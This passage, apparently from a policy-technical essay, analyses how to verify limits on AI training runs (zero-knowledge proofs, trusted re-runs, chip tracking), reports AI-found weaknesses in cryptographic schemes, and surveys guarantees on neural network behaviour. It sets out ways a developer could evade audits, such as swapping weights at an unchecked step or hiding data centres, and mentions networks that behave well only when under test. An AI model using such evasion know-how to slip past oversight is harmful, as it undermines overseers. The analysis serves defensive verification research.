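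The 500,000-fold estimate and the 2 to 10% estimate thus describe different guarantees, and the second guarantee has a serious gap. An inspector who checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps has a 99.996% chance of catching a developer who cheated in 1% of the steps, but only about a 1% chance of catching one who cheated in a single step. A single step could be enough, because the developer could train a stronger model on undeclared chips and swap in its weights between two honest steps. Checking 1,000 full steps would also cost $14 million, which would more than double the overhead at the low end of the estimate.

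The design is much better at enforcing a limit on computing, because far exceeding the limit leaves evidence throughout the declared run. A network larger than the declared one doesn't fit the committed weights, and the inspector's device can count extra steps. If the developer trains on twice the declared data, half the steps use data outside the commitment, so seven random checks would all miss this with probability 1/2⁷, or less than 1%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

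The first version would cover only dense pre-training, in which every part of the network processes every token. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a few parts for each token, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that both are increasingly important in frontier AI development.

### Thirteen open problems

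Floating-point arithmetic causes the main mathematical difficulty. AI chips round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the answer. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. In Freivalds' check, A(Br) and Cr add the same quantities in different orders, so an honest developer would fail it. The blueprint therefore recomputes individual entries one operation at a time, which accounts for over 99% of the proving work.

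A check that tolerated small differences might restore the shortcut. This would require proving a bound that separates ordinary rounding from deliberate changes, and adapting the commitments to approximate values. Another option is to train with whole numbers, for which Freivalds' check already works, but the blueprint mentions no frontier model pre-trained entirely this way.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that a shortcut would make the proofs 10 to 100 times cheaper. This would barely change the 2 to 10% overhead, because proofs are a small part of it, but the same money would prove many more steps. At $14,000 a step, proving all 100,000 steps costs $1.4 billion, or 14 times the cost of training. If proofs were 100 times cheaper, it would cost $14 million, and the developer could no longer swap in other weights at an unchecked step. Finding such a shortcut is a well-defined problem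 for an AI prover, and a proof that none exists would also be useful.

The riskiest item is backpropagation. Nobody had yet demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips use. The target is a network with a million weights. A fundamental obstacle would force a redesign.

Two engineering problems must also be solved. Chips often add numbers in whatever order they become ready, and fixing the order makes the attention part of the backward pass run 23 to 82% slower. The inspector's network device records raw traffic in a format that changes with the software's settings, and nobody has a standard way to match that traffic to the developer's records.

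The table sorts all thirteen problems by the work they mainly need.

| Open problem | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| A shortcut for checking floating-point matrix products | Mathematics |
| A cheaper proof of each multiplication and addition | Mathematics |
| A proof of backpropagation | Mathematics and engineering |
| Telling random hardware errors from cheating | Statistics, using measurements of real chips |
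| Repeatable attention at less than 5% extra cost | Engineering |
| An exact description of each chip's arithmetic | Engineering |
| An open network device that handles 400 gigabits a second | Engineering, with a formal proof of the design |
| Matching network traffic to the developer's records | Engineering |
| A witness for traffic inside each server | Engineering |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Mathematics and engineering |
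| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics and engineering |
| Training spread over several data centres | Mathematics and engineering |
| A translator from ordinary training code | Engineering |

AI systems can write both code and proofs, so they may shorten many of the engineering tasks too. But somebody would still have to build and install hardware for the network device and the witness inside each server.

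### Repeating the work instead of proving it

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep a training transcript, a record of the data, the code and the weights saved during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the RAND report that is the source of the 500,000-fold estimate, explains how an inspector could test such records. A trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides have secured, re-runs random segments of the training and compares the results with the record. The inspector supplies and guards the chips, while the developer controls what information leaves the building, which can be as little as "pass" or "fail".

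Re-running 1% of a $100 million training run costs roughly $1 million, plus the cost of the cluster. This method needs no mathematical breakthrough, because the trusted chips can do floating-point arithmetic directly and the comparison can allow for small differences. However, a developer may be able to construct a plausible transcript of a run that never took place. Baker and colleagues consider detecting such forgeries an open problem and want additional tests for them.

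Repeating work can also add substantial overhead for the developer. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results and later repeats a random sample of the work in trusted hardware. It slowed training by 11 to 36%, which suggests that the blueprint's figure of 2 to 10% may be too low.

Commercial users can also have several companies do the same computation, with a referee to settle any disagreement. If two companies disagree about a run of 100,000 steps, about 17 comparisons of saved weights will find the first step where they differ, and the referee repeats only that step. One honest company is enough to expose a false result. However, every company needs the model and data, which rules this out for rival states. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds such methods harder to apply to training than to inference and leaves open which version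 is best.

Network taps are useful even without zero-knowledge proofs. Baker and colleagues suggest logging a random sample of the traffic between servers and checking for any that the declared work doesn't explain. Owners could add taps to existing machines, though each side would want to inspect the taps for hidden functions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes having an AI system examine the secret material and release only its verdict, and estimates that this is 1 to 4 years away. Both sides would need to trust that system, and the developer must not be able to manipulate it with carefully worded data.

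For an agreement in the next few years, re-running samples on a trusted cluster looks more practical than zero-knowledge proofs of training. The proofs would become more attractive if the governments couldn't agree on a building for the cluster or on whose chips to use.

### Chips that nobody declared

A perfect proof about a declared training run gives no evidence about a run on other chips. Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four checks: that declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large data centres are hidden. Cryptographic proofs address the first two checks, and the inspector's network device helps with the third.

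Compute accounting would address undeclared work more fully. Suppose a known data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the declared jobs account for only 15 million, the owner has to explain the other 6.6 million. The owner might say the chips were idle or the jobs ran slowly, so Baker and colleagues would add sensors for power use and temperature. An idle chip draws much less power than a busy one, and an unusually slow job would itself be suspicious.

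To find hidden data centres, inspectors would track chips from the factory to their destruction and regularly ask owners to produce chips picked at random from the register. As with tampered chips, a small sample is enough to expose large-scale cheating. If an owner had moved 5,000 of 100,000 chips to a secret site, a random sample of 100 would have only a 0.6% chance of including none of them. Chips sold before the register existed are harder to trace, so governments would depend on sales records, satellite images, intelligence agencies, and employees willing to report a violation. None of this requires new mathematics, but inspectors would need access to factories and data centres.

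Baker and colleagues restrict their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months, because smaller projects are too easy to hide and checking them would intrude on ordinary computer users. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even if somebody ran it on a much smaller scale.

### Operations and danger

Better training methods can make a limit on training operations ineffective within a few years. If they halve the operations needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow a model as capable as one that previously needed 1.6 × 10²⁶. A proof that a developer stayed below the limit would still be valid, but it would no longer show that the model lacks the abilities the limit was meant to restrict.

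Lowering the limit each year would help for a while, but a lower limit covers more companies and universities and leaves a violator with fewer chips to hide. Baker and colleagues conclude that such rules probably can't keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced projects, so that governments can prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap.

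A limit on operations is easy to state exactly but only loosely connected to danger. A rule based on test scores measures ability more directly, and the method of Liang and colleagues could enforce it in zero knowledge. But a good test of dangerous abilities is hard to design and may miss the ones nobody thought of. Proofs that need less computation would neither connect the limit more closely to danger nor improve the test.

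### Prospects for an agreement

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that working verification has to exist before negotiations begin, because states don't take unverifiable promises seriously. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. Confidentiality makes AI agreements hard to verify, since no government is likely to show a rival the weights of its best model. Zero-knowledge proofs address this problem directly.

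But a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part of the system. Suppose proofs catch 99.99% of false declarations and inspectors find 40% of hidden data centres. A violator would build a hidden data centre and file truthful declarations about everything else. Better proofs wouldn't raise the odds of catching it, but better chip tracking would. Political will also limits what verification can achieve. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no state has ever invoked the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for demanding an inspection.

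Cheaper proofs would therefore remove one obstacle to an international agreement, though probably not the largest. They could help sooner under domestic law. A company that reports its training runs to the EU is less likely than a hostile government to operate a secret data centre, and the regulator's main problem is that it can't check the company's figures. A $25,000 audit would solve much of that problem if the law also required the company to accept slower training and a device on its network.

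## Mathematical results that could break the cryptography

A $25,000 audit of a training run is worth paying for only if nobody can forge the proofs. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both depend on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. An AI system that solves open problems could disprove one of these beliefs, which would make the world less safe.

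A way to calculate signing keys from public keys would do more damage than a physical attack, because opening a chip in a laboratory reveals only one signing key. The calculation would reveal all of them, including the one a manufacturer uses to certify new devices. A country with 1,000 altered chips could then forge all the chips' reports on a single computer.

### One-way functions and signatures

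A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two 500-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. For an exact definition, let x be a string of n random bits and let f be a function that a computer can evaluate quickly. Then f is one-way if, for every fast algorithm A and every number c,

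Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] < 1/nᶜ once n is large enough

This means an attacker who sees only f(x) has a negligible chance of finding any input that gives the same output. "Fast" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n.

A signature scheme has three algorithms. The first turns random bits into a secret key and a public key, the second signs messages with the secret key, and the third checks signatures with the public key. The scheme is secure if no fast attacker has more than a negligible chance of forging a signature on a new message, even after requesting signatures on other messages.

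In a secure signature scheme, the step from random bits to public key must be one-way, or an attacker could reverse it and rebuild a working secret key. John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is also enough to build such a scheme. Secure signatures therefore exist if and only if one-way functions do, and nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

### Why a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough

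P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If a function is easy to compute, anyone can check a proposed input by computing the function once. So if P = NP, every such function is also easy to reverse, and no one-way functions exist. But cryptography might be insecure even if P ≠ NP.

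P ≠ NP means only that every fast algorithm for certain problems fails on some inputs. An algorithm that recovered all but one in a billion signing keys would also fail on some inputs, but it would still break the signature scheme. Cryptography needs problems that are hard for randomly chosen keys. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that a method for solving random cases of some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) would also solve the hardest cases of a related problem. Random cases of those lattice problems are therefore hard if the related problem is hard in the worst case, which is still an assumption.

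P ≠ NP is also asymptotic, meaning it concerns how running time grows as n increases without limit, while a real key has a fixed length. An exponential attack that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs only about 1.8 billion steps when n = 3,072, which is roughly a second's work. A polynomial attack can still be infeasible, since one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps needs 2⁸⁰⁰ when n = 256.

An algorithm can refute a hardness assumption without being faster on any input that arises in practice. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a logical formula true. The hypothesis is that the worst cases take exponential time (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm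 just tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

### A fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem

Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into it. A practical algorithm for solving large formulas would therefore be a general tool for breaking cryptography. An attacker could write "which secret key matches this public key?" as a formula and solve it. The attacker could also find two datasets with the same fingerprint, commit to one and later reveal the other. Attestation, commitments and ordinary encryption would fail.

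The same algorithm would find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, because checking a proof is fast. It might also expose backdoors in neural networks that stay hidden only because of hardness assumptions. Those are large benefits, but attackers could start breaking the world's cryptography at once, while defenders would need years to replace it.

Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists. Aaronson is 96% confident that P ≠ NP (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95%, and a November result raised it again.

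### Results before December 2026

HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced on 28 July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in it. According to *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026), the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to halve HAWK's effective key strength. Halving the strength halves the exponent in the number of steps an attack takes. For example, an attack that should take 2¹²⁸ steps would take 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion times fewer.

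SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a complete key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, but only for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge. The attack did not extend to the other candidates. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which the French report *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* attributes to the attack. Because nobody had deployed HAWK, the discovery prevented harm, but the same discovery could have been disastrous five years later.

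No widely used signature scheme depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the hypothesis's refutation in October weakens a common argument for trusting any hardness assumption, which is that experts have failed for decades to find a faster method.

The November result that restored some of Aaronson's confidence is a lower bound, a proof that something can't be done quickly. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers. The permanent of a 2 × 2 grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Its determinant is ad − bc, and about n³ additions and multiplications are enough to compute the determinant of an n × n grid. Anthropic's lower bound for the permanent grows like 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's grows like 2 to the power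 (log n)^(5/4).

This is a major theorem, but it doesn't make any key safer. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, Anthropic's bound exceeds n³ only when n passes 134 million. The theorem also covers only calculations made of additions and multiplications, whereas an attacker can use any program. Finally, a hard problem alone doesn't provide a one-way function, which must also be easy for honest users to compute in one direction.

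### The lattice papers and the NSA's warning

Two sets of findings became public within a week, and it is easy to confuse them.

On 30 November Anthropic published papers about a quantum attack on structured lattices. These lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which allows shorter keys. They underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and signatures that resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the papers in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number k of components, each of size n, the attack takes n^O(log n) steps, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. But the standards keep n at 256 and increase k to gain strength, and the notation omits large factors. If the exponent were log₂ n, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps. CIRG estimates that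 it would actually take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions, many more than older attacks need.

Aaronson nevertheless thinks cryptographers can no longer claim that structured lattices are hard for quantum computers. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he notes that researchers often improve such constants, and asks why the standards didn't use unstructured lattices and accept longer keys. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. CIRG expects improvements to the attack but recommends continuing to adopt the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer operations.

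On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up that transition. NSA (2026) explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the new standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

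Neither the companies nor the NSA named the weakened systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA had told operators to look for any use of curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521 but still accepted RSA, an older system based on factoring. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with long keys. The companies' statement confirms that a new weakness exists, but not whether Valsorda's inference is right.

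| System | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| HAWK | Seriously weakened, and withdrawn before anyone deployed it |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Weakened in theory, with no practical loss of security at the sizes in use |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Suspected of a serious weakness, with no public attack |
| P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys | Acceptable to the NSA as a temporary measure |
| Unstructured lattices | No better attack found |

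Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, was more pessimistic about the fourth row. In a post collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

Intel's server attestation has used signatures on P-256, one of the suspect curves, while AMD's SEV-SNP uses P-384. If Valsorda is right, someone might eventually forge Intel's attestation reports without the laboratory equipment that the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks required.

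### Problems worth giving to a prover

The most useful theorem would be that breaking a particular scheme takes at least, say, 2¹⁰⁰ steps for almost every key. This would make that scheme's hardness assumption unnecessary, but is much stronger than P ≠ NP. Several easier results would reduce the risk in the meantime.

One safeguard is to use signatures and proof systems that rest on weaker assumptions. For signatures, the safest practical choice is probably a scheme that uses only a hash function, which computes a fingerprint of data. Before signing one bit, the signer picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes their fingerprints. To sign a 1, she reveals the secret for 1. Anyone can check it against its published fingerprint, but forging a 0 would require reversing the hash function. For a long message, she signs each bit of its 256-bit fingerprint, so with 32-byte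 secrets the signature is 8 kilobytes.

Each set of secrets can sign only one message, but a Merkle tree can gather a million sets under one public fingerprint. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST approved SLH-DSA, a more elaborate scheme from the same family. Its signatures are inconveniently large for some websites, but a chip that reports once a minute could easily send them.

Machine-checked reductions would also help. A reduction is a proof that anyone who could forge a signature could solve a specific mathematical problem about as easily. AI systems could check the published reductions in Lean and calculate how much security each one loses. If turning a forgery into a solution multiplies the work by 2⁴⁰, a problem that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to solve guarantees only that a forgery takes at least 2⁸⁸ steps. But as Hurst points out, such a proof doesn't show how hard the underlying problem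 is.

Some schemes need no hardness assumption. Suppose an inspector and her own network device share two secret random numbers, a and b, both smaller than a prime p. The device sends each message m, written as a number below p, with the tag

t = a × m + b (mod p)

An attacker who has seen one message and its tag can't narrow down the right tag for a different message, so any forgery succeeds with probability 1/p, no matter how fast the attacker's computer is. The two sides need a new secret for each message. The scheme also can't convince a third party, since the inspector could have made the tag herself. It therefore works for the link between the inspector and her own equipment, but not for a chip that must report to several rival governments.

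A commitment can't protect both sides against unlimited computing power. If only one set of weights fits the commitment, an inspector with unlimited power can find it. If several sets fit, a developer with unlimited power can switch between them. For a treaty, it is better to protect the weights absolutely and rely on the cryptographic assumption only to protect the inspector. To cheat, the developer would then have to break the assumption before the audit ended, whereas a rival who recorded a commitment that hid the weights only under the assumption could attack it decades later.

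Chips also need a way to replace their algorithms. The NSA warned that firmware signatures and the keys built into hardware may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. Attackers who can forge the signature on an update can install their own software, so a broken scheme can't safely authorise its own replacement. The FlexHEG rule that k of n parties must approve an update would fail as well, because one attacker could forge every approval. A safer specification is:

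if the device accepts an update, then the update has valid signatures under two unrelated schemes

One of the two schemes could be hash-based. An AI system could probably prove that firmware meets this specification, but manufacturers would have to build the second scheme into new chips.

### Disclosing a dangerous result

No single organisation can repair a mathematical weakness. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order from June requires US agencies to protect their most important systems with the new key-exchange standards by 2030 and the new signatures by 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their own systems by the first half of 2027. Publishing a practical attack before other organisations had converted theirs would help attackers more than defenders.

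Anthropic could publish its lattice attack because the attack was impractical. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Rumours spread during those two weeks. Charles Hoskinson, who had received a briefing, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Someone then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. Adding random data to the title before hashing it, as a proper cryptographic commitment does, would have prevented this.

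The two companies told the government about the weaknesses in deployed systems, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. This was the right order, but secrecy has limits because a warning has to be specific enough to act on. Valsorda drew his conclusion about elliptic curves on the day the NSA published its list, which attackers could also read.

*Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. A short pause gives defenders time, but a long one would leave them unaware of weaknesses that others can find. The attack on HAWK cost $100,000, which many governments and criminal groups can afford. CIRG instead asks laboratories to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they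 spent, since a serious attack that fails is also evidence about a system's security.

A prover asked to show that a scheme is secure may find an attack instead. Its operators should therefore decide beforehand who will see the output and whom they will tell about an attack. A laboratory with a practical attack on a signature scheme can demonstrate it without revealing the method. An independent cryptographer generates a new key pair, gives the laboratory the public key and a message, and checks that the laboratory can forge a valid signature on that message.

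### Which checks would survive

| What fails | What attackers could forge | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs that rely on them | Larger curves for a time, ML-DSA, and hash-based signatures and proofs |
| All elliptic curves and RSA | Attestation from most installed chips | ML-DSA, and hash-based signatures and proofs |
| Structured lattices | ML-DSA signatures | Hash-based signatures and proofs |
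| Every one-way function | All public-key signatures, and proofs that rely on hardness assumptions | One-time tags, seals, guards and repeated computation |

Attestation is the most fragile of these methods because a chip may use the same signature algorithm for its whole working life. Developers can replace a zero-knowledge proof system with a software update, but proofs made under a broken system would no longer be good evidence unless the inspector had already checked them. Re-running samples of training on a trusted cluster would still work even given the result in the last row of the table, if the two governments replaced the digital commitment with a disk in a safe that neither could open alone. An agreement meant to last for decades should keep at least one physical check like this.

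## Guarantees about what a neural network will do

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can show which network a computer is running and how its developer trained it, but not how the network will respond to an input that nobody has tried. Developers mostly rely on tests for that, and n random tests seldom find a failure that occurs on far fewer than one in n inputs.

Suppose a developer runs a network on a million randomly chosen requests and sees no failures. The developer can then be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. If users send a billion requests of the same kind every day, the network could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

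Knowing how a network works can make it much easier to estimate the probability of a rare failure. *Competing with sampling* (Eric Neyman and colleagues, Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, so all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. A tester who ran the network a million times a second would need about 30,000 years to see this happen once. A tester who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate the rate of each and multiply the results. About a million runs for each condition would give a crude estimate, and 100 million runs for each would make each rate accurate to about 10%.

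The shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose some link inside the network makes all three occur together once in 10¹² runs. The true rate is then a million times the estimate, yet 300 million runs would almost certainly not include a single case. Evidence of independence therefore has to come from the network's weights. Researchers have tried to get guarantees from the weights in three ways: proofs about every input in a small region, proofs about average accuracy, and estimates that fall short of proof.

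### Every input in a small region

For an image classifier f, an image x and a small number r, the usual statement to prove is:

for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from x by at most r, f(x′) = f(x)

A verification program calculates bounds on the numbers in each layer. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, a tiny network might take a number t between −1 and 1 and output ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two upper bounds gives a simple bound of 2 on the output. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive at the same time. The program can prove this by splitting the problem at t = 0, since one term is 0 on each side.

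Each neuron whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could produce about 10³⁰ cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Their program, Reluplex, could still verify properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later tools such as α,β-CROWN calculate tighter bounds, so they don't have to check most of the cases separately. They can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but a frontier language model may have a trillion.

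Better provers might raise that limit, but each proof would still be narrow. A proof about one photograph doesn't cover the next one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and a dangerous request may not resemble any prompt that somebody has verified. This kind of proof suits a network that steers an aircraft, because engineers can describe the inputs and the right response exactly, but it suits a chatbot much less well.

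### Short proofs of accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees that cover all inputs at once, though only for very small networks. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. For each network, they aimed to prove that it gives the right answer on at least a fraction b of the inputs, with b as high as possible.

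There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on all of them. The record of that calculation is a proof of the network's exact accuracy. But each extra number in the list makes the calculation more than 64 times as long.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. From this explanation they wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on accuracy directly from the weights. If C is such a program, they proved that

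C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M, for every network M of this design

Running C on a particular network's weights then gives a guarantee for that network. If the explanation behind C is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the bound will probably be weak. One of the programs examines only lists with at most three different numbers and uses the worst of them to bound the rest. The table gives average results for the 151 networks.

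| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Examine lists of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds because the explanation was incomplete. A proof has to assume that every unexplained part of the network adds the largest error it could. If 100 parts each add an unexplained error of up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total of 1, even though unrelated errors would mostly cancel and typically total no more than about 0.1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of worst-case errors as a key challenge for the method, and a large network has far more than 100 parts.

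*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any account of how a network works, since a more accurate account gives a tighter bound and a simpler account gives a shorter proof. Finding these proofs would suit AI provers, because a computer can score each attempt by its length and bound. But nobody knows whether there are short proofs of anything important about large networks for AI provers to find.

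### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's methods treat two errors as independent, rather than assuming the worst, when nobody knows of a connection between them. They revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. This gives a mechanistic estimate, which is worked out from a network's weights rather than by running it on samples. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the centre described earlier experiments in which methods that used the weights beat simple sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. The group then moved to simpler networks, where it could develop a theory.

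Its central conjecture is the matching sampling principle, which says roughly that anything one can estimate by sampling, one can estimate at least as well from the weights. To state it more exactly, let M(θ, c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ on an input x in a context c. For every network design there is an estimator G, and for all weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every ε > 0:

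1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Averaged over random contexts c, the squared error of G as an estimate of the mean of M over x is at most ε² times the variance of M over x.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what a tester achieves by running the network on 1/ε² random inputs. Without the context, π could contain the mean and G could copy it. Since π is too short to list the answers for every context, it has to contain information about how the network works.

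The third condition has no formal definition. Michael Winer, in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, offers the rule of thumb that an estimator should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the only argument available is a crude one that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic one should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because there is no reason to think those 100 inputs are typical. The rule is meant for a network that behaves well whenever it might be under test.

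The principle isn't yet a formal statement because its third condition hasn't been defined, and without that condition the principle is trivial, since sampling satisfies the other two. Researchers can avoid needing the definition by asking for an estimator that beats sampling. The claim that an estimator does so is about time and error, and a proof assistant can check it.

The principle also gives only a weak guarantee about rare events. If a catastrophe has a small probability p, the variance is about p, so the second condition allows a squared error of ε²p. To keep the error within a tenth of p, ε² must be at most p/100, and the estimator may then take as long as 100/p runs of the network. For the catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁸, that is 10²⁰ runs. The Alignment Research Center expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks,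 which have more structure to exploit. The safety case depends on this expectation, which isn't part of the principle.

An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so a second version of the principle adds that for every training method there is a way to build π during training, in at most a constant times the time that training takes. If the constant were 1, training the network and building π would take up to twice as long as training alone. Neyman considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but a company competing with others might disagree.

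### Averages without samples

The best support for the principle comes from untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a function such as ReLU to every entry of the result. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over these inputs.

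A small example shows how to compute a network's mean output without running it. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. After ReLU, the mean is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. A second neuron receives 4x₁ − 3x₂, which has the same distribution, so its mean after ReLU is the same. If the network's output is twice the first neuron plus the second, its mean is three times 5/√(2π), or about 5.98.

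A further ReLU layer is harder, because the sum of the two neurons no longer follows a bell curve. The method therefore keeps track of cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the mean of

(X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y) × (Z − mean of Z)

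For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants of third or higher order are zero, so they measure how far a distribution departs from the bell curve. Christiano, Neyman and Mark Xu introduced the idea of carrying cumulants through a calculation in 2022. For a network, it works like this:

1. Choose the highest order K to track, and write down the cumulants of the input.
2. At each matrix of weights, combine the old cumulants into new ones. For example, the covariance of new neurons i and j is the sum of WᵢₐWⱼᵦ times the covariance of old neurons a and b, over all a and b.
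3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a series of polynomials, and use its first terms to approximate the new cumulants.
4. At the last layer, report the mean.

In a wide layer, each neuron adds up many weakly related numbers, so the sum is nearly Gaussian and ignoring the higher cumulants causes little error. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. The covariance of two different neurons is usually about 1/√n, but a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as the network widens, so they had to treat terms that repeat a neuron separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

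They also proved a theorem for networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided ε² is at most about 1/n². The theorem bounds the average error over random weights. If the average squared error is ε², at most 1% of networks can have an error above 10ε, but someone who chose the weights deliberately could put a network in that 1%.

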